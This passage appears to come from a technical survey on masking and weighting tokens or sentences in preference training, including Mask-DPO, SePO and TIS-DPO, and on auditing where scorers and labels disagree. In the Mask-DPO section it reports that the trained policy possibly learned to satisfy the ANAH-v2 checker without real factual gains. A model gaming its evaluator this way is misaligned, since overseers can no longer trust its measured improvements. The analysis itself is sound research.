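Medical statisticians faced the same problem when they compared new diagnostic tests with imperfect older ones. One practice, called discrepant resolution, was to run a third test only on the cases where the first two disagreed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against using the corrected results to estimate accuracy, because the practice assumes that the first two tests are right whenever they agree. According to its guidance, even a perfect third test can show only which of the two is right more often, not by how much. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) recommended also testing some of the cases where the two tests agree.

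Studies of language-model data have the same gap. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) compared the original labels on 160 examples from each of four factual-consistency datasets with the judgements of several language models. Two experts re-judged every disagreement without seeing either verdict. Depending on the dataset, the models disagreed with 17.5% to 39.4% of the labels, and the experts found 6.2% to 21.2% of all labels wrong. Dividing the second rate by the first shows that the models were right in 28% of disagreements on the paraphrase dataset and 62% on the dialogue dataset. However, the researchers assumed that the label was right wherever the models agreed with it, so these figures leave out any errors the models and labels shared.

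An audit of a scorer can avoid this gap as follows:

1. Sample parts at random from all four combinations of label and rating, including the two in which they agree.
2. Have each part judged by a source that trained neither the labels nor the scorer, such as subject experts, a reference text or a formal proof checker.
3. Hide the label and the scorer's rating from anyone who judges.
4. Weight each result by how common its combination is in the full training data.
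5. Report the results separately by topic, style and language, with confidence intervals.

These samples are enough to recover both error rates and the overlap. Let $d$ be the share of parts in disagreement, $a$ the share of disagreements in which the scorer is right, and $k$ the share of agreements in which both are wrong. Then

$$c = (1-d)k, \qquad e = da + c, \qquad s = d(1-a) + c$$

where $c$ is the share of all parts that both get wrong. With $d = 0.24$, $a = 0.917$ and $k = 0.105$, this returns the 8% overlap and the error rates of 30% and 10%. Without $k$, none of the three can be calculated.

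Hiding the label matters because judges tend to follow an answer presented to them as correct. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had language models look for errors in physics solutions. When the researchers told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was right, the share of faulty solutions the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. A scorer that reads the reference answer can therefore adopt errors from the answer key. Of 99 questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a defective reference answer.

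Human auditors also make mistakes, especially about where an error lies. In the same study, physicists and a procedure based on a debate between models agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79% of the time. When both named a faulty step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time. If an auditor misjudges a random 10% of parts, a true error rate of 4.5% among kept labels will appear as 13.6%. Disputed cases therefore need a second judge.

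### How large the sample must be

For a share $p$ measured on $n$ independent parts, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If the scorer is right in 79% of disagreements, an auditor must check about 255 of them to measure this share to within 5 points. Auditing the agreements usually takes a larger sample. If 10.5% of kept labels are wrong, a sample of 100 gives an interval from about 4.5% to 16.5%, which is barely narrow enough to distinguish heavy overlap between the scorer's errors and the label errors from independence. A sample of 400 narrows the interval to between 7.5% and 13.5%.

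Errors in the same response are not independent, since one misunderstanding can affect several sentences. If the auditor checks six sentences per response and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the variance doubles (1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2), so the auditor needs 800 sentences instead of 400. Sampling one sentence from each of 400 responses avoids this.

Finding the scorer's blind spots in rare kinds of text requires a separate sample of each kind. Suppose 2% of the training text is in Welsh, where the scorer's error rate is 40% instead of 10%. With $e$ at 30%, the scorer is right in only 39% of disagreements about Welsh text, but its figure for all text falls only from 79% to 78%. A random sample of 400 parts would contain about eight in Welsh. If the auditor found no errors in those eight, the 95% upper confidence limit on the Welsh error rate would still be 31%. Finding none in 100 Welsh parts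 would lower that limit to 3%.

### What people found in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, the final answer and the steps deserve different labels more often on harder problems. In *ProcessBench* (2024), human annotators checked solutions with a correct final answer and found a faulty step in 3.5% of those from the easiest problem set, 18.8% and 32.2% from the two middle sets, and 51.8% from the hardest, Omni-MATH.

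These are shares of solutions, but the formula needs shares of steps. The benchmark's solutions average about 7.6 steps. Half of the correct-answer Omni-MATH solutions contain an error, so if each of those had one wrong step, only about 7% of the steps in correct-answer solutions would be wrong. A scorer with a 10% error rate would then be right in about 40% of its disagreements with the label on those steps. The true figure is probably higher, because later steps can also be wrong.

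*Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports an audit of such disagreements. The researchers took 90 solutions in which a 70-billion-parameter model had reached the right answer but a 7-billion-parameter evaluator had flagged a step. They read the first flagged step in each solution and found that 44.4% of these steps contained a real error. Another 23.3% were sound reasoning, 18.9% planned the solution or restated the problem, and 13.3% were steps that the software had split in the wrong place. The 95% interval for the 44.4% runs from about 34% to 55%, so the sample is too small to show whether the evaluator or the label was right more often. The sample also contains no cases where the evaluator missed an error.

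Stronger models make such errors too, though few of them affect the answer. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a reasoning error. In eight of these, the error was in an exploratory attempt or the model repaired it; in seven, it concerned a side claim; and in seven, it was a numerical or algebraic slip that didn't change the requested conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. Before judging whether the other 22 are label errors, the auditor has to decide whether training is meant to reward every true statement or only a sound route to the answer.

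A scorer's overall accuracy can mislead. In the same study, giving the models the correct answer raised the share of errors they detected by 30 points in wrong-answer solutions, which the label already marks as bad. In the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a faulty step, detection changed by −8 points, with an interval from −20 to +3. The extra detections therefore came almost entirely where the scorer and the label would agree anyway.

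A result in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* seems to contradict this evidence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare solutions to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with reference solutions, and found almost no correct answers with invalid reasoning. Newer models probably reason better on these problems, but a judge that can see the correct answer may also miss faulty steps that lead to it. The human step labels in *ProcessBench* are stronger evidence that such errors exist, though not of how often current models make them.

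### Right preferences for the wrong reasons

A model choosing between two responses can guess correctly half the time, so a correct preference is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a correct mathematical answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also tested this, by comparing the critiques that models wrote before choosing with human critiques of the same responses. When the models chose correctly, their critiques were still flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised 7-billion-parameter reward model. Gemini 2.5 Pro also made the comparisons. These percentages are approximate, because variants of the comparison correctly judged between 39 and 46 of the 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand.

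*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), by Wang, Liu and colleagues, breaks human explanations into separate reasons and counts how many a model also gives. The best of 19 models gave only about 40% of them. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost 50% lower. In one example, people preferred a set of advertisements partly because it kept to a length limit. o3-mini chose the same set, but because it had a heading that mentioned the limit and used emoji. A model that doesn't give the human reasons isn't necessarily wrong, since it may give a valid reason that the annotator left out. Still, a scorer's accuracy on whole responses is a poor estimate of $s$, which has to be measured on the parts that the mask will keep or drop.

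### When people disagree without anyone being wrong

The formula assumes that every part has one correct label, which is often false for preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, after the researchers set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers classified samples of these pairs by the cause of disagreement, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while factual or other errors in the responses were a cause in 14% and 24%.

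Treating all disagreement as error therefore overestimates $e$. Shen, Sharma and Qin cite earlier work in which annotators agreed 73% of the time on general instructions. If every pair had a right answer and annotators erred independently, this would imply that each annotator was wrong about 16% of the time, because two such annotators would disagree on $2 \times 0.16 \times 0.84$, or about 27%, of pairs. Much of that 16% may be differences in taste. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that an independent reward model preferred the rejected response for some pairs in public datasets, and these disagreements may not all be labeling errors either.

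Some labelling errors can be distinguished from differences in taste. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) counts it as an error when the preferred response has a lower quality rating than the rejected one, because the two labels contradict each other. It treats rating differences that don't reverse the preference as legitimate disagreement. Stating the standard in advance also helps. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found many pairs that even trained annotators could not confidently rank, and language models labelled pairs more accurately when they had a written description of the preference to apply.

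An audit should have several people judge each part and allow them to answer that no single label is right. The FDA warns against discarding unclear test results, and suggests calculating accuracy twice, once counting them as positive and once as negative. Suppose the scorer is right in 120 of 200 disagreements, the label in 50, and neither in 30. The scorer's share is 60% if those 30 are counted for the label, and 75% if they are counted for the scorer.

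Reward models often miss disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that they favoured one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. Even on pairs that most annotators called a tie, one 27-billion-parameter model gave the response it scored higher an average 76% chance of winning, against 84% on pairs with a clear preference. A mask based on a scorer like this can train the policy on the majority's preference alone. Suppose 60% of annotators reject answers with long explanations, 40% prefer them, and the scorer always rates the explanations bad. If each label counts equally, ordinary training pushes against the explanations by a net 20 points. The mask drops the 40 points in their favour, which raises the net push against them to 60.

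## Setting the rule that turns scores into a mask

Most scorers give each part a number, so researchers need a rule that converts the numbers into a mask. The choice of rule matters even when the scores are good, because two rules can penalise different text given the same scores.

### Five rules applied to one response

Suppose a rejected response has six equally long sentences, and the scorer rates their quality 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6. Because the response as a whole is labeled bad, a mask should keep the penalty on the low-scoring sentences and remove it from the others. The last two columns show how much sentence 4 counts in the loss, depending on the denominator.

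| Rule | Sentences penalised | Sentence 4, dividing by six | Sentence 4, dividing by total weight kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 1 to 6 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 3, 4 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Lowest half of the response | 3, 4, 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Ranking across the dataset, if the cutoff falls at 0.3 | 4 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Everything from the first error on | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
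| Soft weights of one minus the score | All, in part | 0.13 | 0.33 |

A fixed threshold can keep the penalty on every sentence of an answer that is bad throughout, and on no sentence of a good answer that an annotator rejected by mistake. But which sentences it selects depends on the scorer's scale. If the scorer rated everything 0.2 higher, only sentence 4 would fall below 0.5.

A rule that selects a fixed share of each response depends only on the order of the scores, so the shift would not change the mask. But the amount of bad text varies between responses. The Curie answer has one false sentence, and a rule that penalises the lowest-scoring half would also penalise two true ones.

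A ranking across the whole dataset puts the sentences of all responses in one list and keeps the penalty on, say, the lowest-scoring tenth, so the score threshold depends on the data. Many rejected responses then receive no penalty. If the scorer rates one kind of text too low, such as text in a language it handles badly, that text receives a large share of the penalties.

The first-error rule suits chains of reasoning, where a later step can follow correctly from a mistake. Sentences 5 and 6 have decent scores, but they may build on sentences 3 and 4. In a list of separate facts, like the Curie answer, the sentences don't depend on each other this way. The rule also relies heavily on one judgement, so if the scorer wrongly gave sentence 1 a score of 0.45, the rule would penalise the whole response.

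Soft weights multiply each part's update by a number between 0 and 1. Here, one minus the score gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4. Every sentence keeps some of its label, so an error the scorer misses is still penalized, though often too little to discourage it. The unchecked division from the earlier example appears in five wrong solutions and one right one. If the scorer always rates that step 0.9, the total push on it is 0.9 × 1.732 − 5 × 0.1 × 0.577, or +1.27, compared with +1.73 under a hard mask and −1.15 without a mask. If the right solution's reward kept its full weight, the penalties would have to keep more than 60% of theirs to discourage the step.

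Experiments don't show that either soft or hard masks are better in general. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ranked tokens by attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the preceding text when it writes a token. Soft weights based on entropy raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 34.4 to 37.4. Hard masks lowered the average to 31.7 when they kept only the lowest-entropy fifth of each response's tokens, and to 22.1 when they kept only the highest-entropy fifth.

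Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*. They set a fixed frequency threshold for the whole dataset and masked the roughly 50 most common token types, such as "the" and the comma. The hard mask won 53.1% of comparisons on a chat benchmark, against 50.6% for soft weights and 50.4% for plain DPO. Neither study used quality ratings, so it is still unclear whether a hard mask or soft weights would work better with a quality scorer.

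Soft weights can also use the policy's confidence without treating it as a sign of quality. In a failed response, *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) gives larger penalties to the tokens that the policy wrote most confidently. The largest penalties therefore go to confident errors, but also to routine words that the policy had good reason to be confident about.

### What to divide the loss by

If the loss averages over all six sentences, each has a weight of 1/6. The threshold of 0.5 removes four of them, leaving sentences 3 and 4. If the loss still divides by six, those two keep their weight of 1/6, and the response's total penalty falls to a third. If it divides by two instead, each has a weight of 1/2, which triples its penalty. If the scorer has misjudged sentence 3, dividing by two gives a good sentence three times its original penalty.

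The effect grows as the mask keeps fewer tokens. Li and colleagues kept 20% of tokens, so dividing by the number of kept tokens instead of the total gave each one about five times the weight. When they trained on the 20% with the highest entropy, the model learned little if they divided by the total, but gradients spiked and response lengths became erratic if they divided by the number kept. Training on the 20% with the lowest entropy was stable either way.

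Dividing by the total number of tokens is the safer default for a disagreement mask, because it removes the disputed terms without amplifying the rest. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) instead uses soft weights that add up to the number of tokens. This preserves the response's overall influence, but any penalty removed from one token moves to others.

In DPO, a mask can increase the update on the remaining tokens even if the denominator stays the same, because it changes the pair's weight $w$. Let $k$ be the kept tokens' contribution to $\beta[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]$ and $d$ the dropped tokens' contribution. Saini and colleagues show that masking changes the weight from $\sigma(-k-d)$ to $\sigma(-k)$. If $k$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 1, the weight rises from 0.18 to 0.38, which roughly doubles the update on every kept token.

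### Random masks leave the average update unchanged

Dropping tokens does not necessarily change what the policy learns on average. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, keep token $t$ with probability $p_t$ and multiply its update by $1/p_t$ when they keep it. Write $g_t$ for the token's ordinary update, $A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. Since $m_t$ is 1 with probability $p_t$ and 0 otherwise, its average is $p_t$, and so

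$$\mathbb{E}_m\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{m_t}{p_t}\, g_t\right] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{p_t}{p_t}\, g_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t g_t$$

A random mask with a keep probability of 1/3 keeps two of the six sentences on average and triples their weight. The threshold mask with the smaller denominator also triples the weight of two sentences, but they are always sentences 3 and 4. The random mask's selection varies from draw to draw, so over many draws each sentence's weight averages out to its ordinary value.

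Reweighting adds noise, because the average squared size of a token's update grows by a factor of $1/p_t$. Sang and colleagues found this noise tolerable when they kept a random half of the tokens. Over five runs, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 76.8% on MATH, the same as with full training, and 24.5% on a 2024 competition, compared with 25.7% with full training. When they always kept the first half, the scores fell to 63.3% and 19.0%. The later tokens in that setup have a keep probability of zero, which reweighting can't correct. A second model's competition score fell from 25.9% to 19.0% under random masking, although the margins of error overlapped.

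The probabilities can differ between positions. *PS-PPO* (Hwang and Kim, 2026) sets each one according to how uncertain the final reward still is at that position. Every probability is above zero, and training divides each selected position's contribution by its probability, so the update matches the full update on average.

A quality scorer could set the keep probabilities in the same way, but the mask would then fail to remove label noise. If sentence 1 had a keep probability of 0.1 and counted ten times when kept, it would still receive its full undeserved penalty on average. Reweighting preserves the average objective, including its label noise, so a mask can remove that noise only by changing the objective.

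### A mask based on scores creates a new reward

The change in the objective equals the average of the updates that the mask removes. Leaving out averaging constants, the difference between masked and full training is

$$\mathbb{E}[g_{\text{mask}}] - \mathbb{E}[g_{\text{full}}] = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (1 - m_t)\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

*MRC-MMAgent* (2026) derives this term and explains that it usually doesn't vanish because a score-based mask depends on what the policy wrote. Subtracting a constant from every response's reward also changes individual updates, but those changes average out to zero because the constant is the same whatever the policy writes.

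The missing term can be small. *Learn Where Outcomes Diverge* (2026), which masks phases of a robot's actions during training, shows that the resulting bias is no larger than a sum over phases, where each phase adds its gradient size times its chance of removal. The method mostly drops phases with small gradients, which keeps this sum low. A disagreement mask selects parts by their ratings instead, so its bias is not guaranteed to be small.

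The mask can also be written as a reward. Since $m_t A = A - (1 - m_t)A$, dropping a token is equivalent to adding a bonus that exactly cancels its advantage. In the group of eight solutions, that bonus is +0.577 for a dropped token in a wrong solution and −1.732 for one in a right solution. Under the rule that drops all disagreements, each token's effective advantage becomes

$$m_t A = \begin{cases} \max(A, 0) & \text{if the scorer rates the part good} \\ \min(A, 0) & \text{if the scorer rates the part bad} \end{cases}$$

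This is a new token-level reward, although it affects only the token's own update.

As a result, the rewards and penalties on an opening line shared by all eight solutions no longer cancel. If the scorer rates the line good, only the two rewards remain, totaling +3.46, and if it rates the line bad, only the six penalties remain, totaling −3.46. The policy learns to write the line more or less often, even though the line doesn't affect which of the eight solutions succeed.

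*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) shows that token weights in DPO correspond to weighting both the reward and the drift penalty by token. Masking a token by setting its weight to zero therefore also removes the direct penalty for drifting on that token.

Masking changes the training objective, which can do harm even if the scorer is right. In *MRC-MMAgent*, one model solves a problem, inspects its own answer and continues if it finds a fault. The researchers tried a mask that chose which stages to train based on whether each was actually correct. The training reward fell substantially, and the model used its tools less. The researchers argue that a stage can be correct and still contribute to failure, as when the inspection rightly rejects an answer but gives a reason too vague to help. However, the masked version also divided the loss by the number of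 kept tokens, which may explain part of the drop in reward.

### A random mask as the control

A score-based mask reduces the amount of training signal, may amplify what remains, and changes the reward. Comparing it only with unmasked training can't separate these effects. Comparing it with a random mask that has the same size and denominator shows how much of the result comes from the scorer's choice of parts.

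Cho, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *GRIT*, ran this comparison on models that answer questions about text in images. In correct answers, they took the half of the tokens with the least attention on the image, then dropped the half of that group with the most spread-out attention. Accuracy on their benchmark was 64.7% without a mask, 62.4% with a random mask and 74.9% with their mask, a gain of 10.2 points over no mask and 12.5 over the random one. An inverted mask, which dropped the tokens that theirs kept, scored 59.0%, but it removed about three times as many tokens, which may explain some of the drop.

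A random control mask must match the scorer's mask in the number of positions dropped, not the number of token types. Saini and colleagues compared their mask, which removed 50 frequent types, with one that removed 50 random types. The random mask scored 50.2%, close to plain DPO. But the frequent types made up 36% of the text in held-out responses, whereas 50 random types would typically cover very little, so the random mask removed far less of the training signal. The control should also drop the same share of good-labelled and bad-labelled text as the scorer's mask, because otherwise it changes the balance between rewards and penalties. If the scorer rates whole sentences, the control should drop whole sentences.

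Reweighting is a second control. *Informed Masking* (2026) used it with diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right. Choosing the training tokens by a score raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 35.5% to 37.3%, and a version reweighted to preserve the original objective reached 37.2%. The benefit there came from training on more informative tokens. If a mask instead works by removing label noise, reweighting should eliminate most of the benefit because it brings the noise back.

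The control should also get as much tuning as the mask. When Saini and colleagues masked about 25, 50 and 100 token types, the win rates were 48.2%, 53.1% and 42.7%, so two of the three settings did worse than no mask. In contrast, when Cho and colleagues varied their two cutoffs from 30% to 70%, accuracy stayed between 75.1% and 77.7%, though these runs also included a reward for attention to the image.

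### When to drop, weight or leave the label alone

An audit can estimate $q$, the probability that a bad label is wrong for parts with a given score. If penalising a bad part does as much good as penalising a good part does harm, the expected benefit of the penalty is $(1 - q) - q$, or $1 - 2q$. Dropping the penalty is therefore right when $q$ is above one half. Below that, a weight of $1 - 2q$ gives the same average update as correct labels would. The same reasoning applies to rewards on parts of good-labelled responses.

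Whether to drop a label can depend on whether the response was rejected or preferred. For the earlier scorer with a 10% error rate, $q$ is 0.98 in disagreements on rejected answers like the Curie one, which justifies dropping the label. On mostly accurate preferred answers, $q$ is only 0.32, so the label should stay, possibly with less weight. A researcher could then mask only the rejected answers. Cho and colleagues mask only correct answers, because the outcome check can miss a misread image when the answer is correct.

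If the audit is too small to estimate $q$ well, soft weights with a minimum are safer than dropping parts. Wu and colleagues similarly recommend adding token rewards to the advantage with a smaller coefficient when the process reward model is less reliable, or increasing the coefficient gradually during training. The minimum weight has to be high enough to matter, as the division example showed. For kinds of text the audit did not cover, or responses whose parts succeed or fail together, it is better to leave the label unchanged.

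Some tokens should also never be masked, because the scorer has no sound basis for rating them. A fact checker, for example, cannot judge a comma or the token that ends a response. Such tokens appear in good and bad responses alike, so their rewards and penalties largely cancel in ordinary training. But if the scorer consistently rates the end token bad, the mask removes its rewards and keeps its penalties, and the policy may learn to keep writing. For similar reasons, Cho and colleagues never mask punctuation, mathematical operators or the tags that mark the answer.

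## Masking pairs of preferred and rejected responses

Mask-DPO uses a sentence-level fact checker to exclude false sentences in the preferred response and true sentences in the rejected response from the training loss. Other methods use token scores instead, and many of them give tokens different weights without excluding any.

### What Mask-DPO keeps

Let $h(s)$ be DPO's log-ratio $h$ for a single sentence $s$, given the prompt and the earlier sentences. DPO adds up $h(s)$ over every sentence in both responses. Gu and colleagues keep only the sentences whose rating matches the response's label:

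$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{s \in y_w,\ \text{rated true}} h(s)\; - \sum_{s \in y_l,\ \text{rated false}} h(s)\Big]\Big)$$

As in GRPO, the mask also stops the updates on shared text from cancelling. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers about Marie Curie share their first five sentences and differ only in the last, which correctly ends "in chemistry" in the preferred answer. Under DPO, the terms for the first five sentences cancel exactly because their context is the same in both answers, so only the last sentences affect the update. Mask-DPO drops the five shared sentences from the rejected answer but keeps them in the preferred one, so training makes them more likely.

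That is an advantage if the five sentences are true. If one of them is false and the checker misses the error, DPO leaves the sentence alone, while Mask-DPO reinforces it.

Masking by sentence is also coarse. The last sentence of the rejected answer correctly dates Curie's second Nobel Prize to 1911 but wrongly gives the field as "medicine", and the mask keeps the penalty on the whole sentence. Gu and colleagues expect ratings of clauses or phrases to work better, but say that suitable checkers are lacking.

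### The checker that built the mask also chose the pairs

Gu and colleagues built their preference pairs from automated ratings instead of human preferences. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 32 answers to each of about 8,000 questions, and a checker called ANAH-v2 rated every sentence against reference material. The checker labels a sentence as stating no facts, being free of errors, contradicting the reference, or being unverifiable. The first two labels count as good. For each question, the answer with the highest share of good sentences became the preferred response, and the one with the lowest share became the rejected response.

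The overall label therefore summarises the same ratings that determine the mask, so the errors of the label and the scorer are not independent. If ANAH-v2 wrongly accepts a certain kind of claim, that mistake helps an answer containing the claim become the preferred one and then keeps the claim in training. The data contain no other judgement that could correct the mistake. With human labels, a mask could remove evidence that the scorer is wrong. The labels here contain no such evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much harm removing it would do.

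Under the four verdicts, an answer that claims less can also score higher, because a sentence without facts counts as good and a true claim that the checker cannot verify counts as bad.

### Two checkers disagree about the size of the gain

The test set contains 177 questions on topics that do not appear in training. Gu and colleagues graded the answers with ANAH-v2 and with FactScore, an automatic evaluator that breaks an answer into single claims and was not used to build these pairs.

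| Model | ANAH-v2 score | FactScore | Correct facts per answer (FactScore) | Incorrect facts per answer (FactScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.19 | 19.43 | 5.95 | 21.29 |
| DPO on the same pairs | 68.44 | 23.43 | 5.71 | 18.98 |
| Mask-DPO | 77.53 | 25.56 | 5.90 | 18.59 |

The mask raises plain DPO's score by 9.1 points on ANAH-v2 and by 2.1 points on FactScore. Because the two evaluators use different units, relative changes are also worth comparing. The mask cuts the share of bad sentences by 29% on ANAH-v2 and the share of incorrect facts by about 3% on FactScore.

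However, the gain from plain DPO shrinks by about the same proportion. Training as a whole gained 28.3 points as measured by ANAH-v2 and 6.1 as measured by FactScore, and the mask accounts for about a third of the gain on both. The policy probably learned to satisfy ANAH-v2 in ways that don't improve its FactScore results, but nothing in the table suggests that the mask made this worse than DPO alone.

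The FactScore results also give some support to the idea behind the mask. Plain DPO reduced the number of correct facts per answer from 5.95 to 5.71, but with the mask the number was 5.90. This would be expected if the mask protects true sentences in rejected answers. The change is small, and Gu and colleagues average five repetitions without reporting how much they varied.

The paper argues that the policy did not seriously exploit the checker, because DPO pairs built with ANAH-v2 gave better results than pairs built with FactScore even when FactScore did the grading (23.43 against 22.67). It concedes that exploitation cannot be ruled out.

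On 183 requests for biographies, a task outside the training data, FactScore rose from 30.29 to 39.39. Incorrect facts per answer fell by about half, from 31.57 to 15.24, but correct facts also fell, from 16.83 to 12.16. The untrained 70-billion-parameter version of Llama scored a similar 40.47 with almost twice as many correct facts. Gu and colleagues do not report biography results for DPO on the same pairs, so the mask may not have caused the drop in correct facts.

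One of their examples shows how an answer can lose content. When asked what a hei-tiki is, the original model answered that this Māori pendant is carved from greenstone and that women traditionally wore it. Both details match the reference text. After training, the answer omits them, and its last lines repeat that the pendant is culturally significant.

Masking doesn't make up for badly matched pairs either. In one variant, the policy wrote the preferred answers with the reference document in its prompt and the rejected answers without it. The ANAH-v2 score fell to 39.43, below the untrained model's 49.19, although the preferred answers should have been more accurate. Gu and colleagues suspect that the difference between the prompts caused the drop.

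### SePO trains on the 30% of tokens that best fit the label

Most preference data has no reference text to check against. SePO, from Yang and colleagues, needs only response-level labels because it scores tokens with a small DPO-trained model. It keeps the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in each preferred response and the lowest-scoring 30% in each rejected response.

SePO is stricter than dropping only the tokens that disagree with the label, because it also drops tokens that agree only mildly. But it always keeps 30% of tokens, so even if every token in a rejected response has a good score, training still penalises the lowest-scoring ones.

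The loss compares the average log-probabilities of the kept tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SePO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(u(y_w) - u(y_l)\big), \qquad u(y) = \frac{\gamma}{0.3\,T} \sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the scale, and there is no reference model. Dividing by the number of kept tokens gives each one about 3.3 times the weight it would have in an average over the whole response. SimPO, an earlier variant of DPO, also averages log-probabilities without a reference model, but over all tokens.

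Yang and colleagues trained five policies on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs, with scorers of roughly 1 billion parameters. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which GPT-4o compared each model's answers with GPT-4's. The last row uses HH-RLHF, an older dataset with weaker responses.

| Policy and training data | Before training | DPO | SimPO | SePO |
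|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, UltraFeedback | 4.2% | 10.2% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| LLaMA2-Chat 7B, UltraFeedback | 4.6% | 8.5% | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| LLaMA2-Chat 13B, UltraFeedback | 12.0% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 15.5% |
| LLaMA2-Chat 13B, HH-RLHF | 12.0% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 13.6% |

SePO had the best Arena-Hard result for all five policies, but the margins are narrow. Its lead over SimPO on the 13-billion-parameter model is equivalent to about four prompts out of 500.

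Dropping tokens may not explain the lead, either. Yang and colleagues varied the share of tokens they kept and measured the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, another chat benchmark. The win rate rose from 8.4% with one tenth of the tokens to 14.8% with half, then stayed near 14.7% as they kept more. With nearly all the tokens, the same loss therefore still beat SimPO, which scored 13.6%. On UltraFeedback, the selection seems mainly to save computation. Yang and colleagues report up to 60% fewer GPU hours.

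For the smallest LLaMA policy, keeping more of the preferred responses generally improved results. Keeping 90% of the tokens in rejected responses instead of 10% made results worse in four of five settings. This fits the earlier point that labels are more often wrong for the parts of a rejected response.

The results on HH-RLHF are the better evidence for masking. DPO, SimPO and two other methods that train on every token all made the 13-billion-parameter model worse, while SePO improved it by 1.6 points on Arena-Hard and 0.4 on AlpacaEval 2. If masking helped only by reducing exposure to poor data, SePO would have harmed the model less than DPO did, but would not have improved it. A random mask of the same size would have tested this directly, but the comparison did not include one.

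### When SePO makes the policy worse

The scorer's quality mattered a great deal. Yang and colleagues trained scorers on random fractions of UltraFeedback and measured the resulting policies on AlpacaEval 2. A scorer trained on less than 40% of the data made the 1.1-billion-parameter policy perform worse than it had at the start. The threshold was 50% for the 7-billion-parameter policy and 70%, or about 43,000 pairs, for the 13-billion-parameter one. Bad selection harms larger policies more, which limits how far a small scorer can direct the training of a strong model.

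Yang and colleagues also prove that, on average, a scorer trained on a random sample of the data gives a whole response a reward no higher than one from a scorer trained on all the data. But SePO's mask depends on how the scorer ranks tokens within a response, which the theorem does not cover.

The scorer's size had a similar effect. For a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, a scorer with 410 million parameters gave a win rate of 13%, better than DPO. A scorer with 70 million parameters gave about 5.7%, barely above the 5.0% before training. The smallest scorers gave most tokens similar scores, so which tokens fell in the lowest 30% was partly arbitrary.

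A scorer can also fail because it learned from the wrong kind of data. Gu and colleagues used SePO's published scorer for their factual questions and reported a score of 58.45, against 68.44 for plain DPO. The sentence counts printed beside the 58.45 give a score of only about 29, so one of the figures must be wrong, but SePO scores below DPO either way.

SePO gained least in mathematics and coding, where it was the best method in 40% of comparisons, compared with 70% for writing and general questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on scattered tokens breaks up the logic of a solution. The evidence is weak because these scores come from a benchmark with 80 questions in eight categories.

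### Weighting tokens with a second model

Several methods use scores like SePO's but give every token some weight. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) trains two scorers with DPO, one on the original pairs and one on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. The token score $r_t$ is the log of the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's, limited to the range from −0.5 to 1.5. A token's weight is $e^{r_t}$ in a preferred response and $e^{-r_t}$ in a rejected one.

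These weights range from 0.61 to 4.5 in preferred responses and from 0.22 to 1.65 in rejected ones. They are never zero, so the method never drops a disagreement. In preferred responses, it mostly amplifies the tokens that the scorers favour.

On a safety dataset, a safety classifier accepted 96.7% of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers after training with TIS-DPO, compared with 74.4% after DPO. Helpfulness scores from another model barely changed. When Liu and colleagues replaced the two trained scorers with one model given opposite prompts, such as instructions to be a harmless or a harmful assistant, the classifier accepted only 75.9% of answers.

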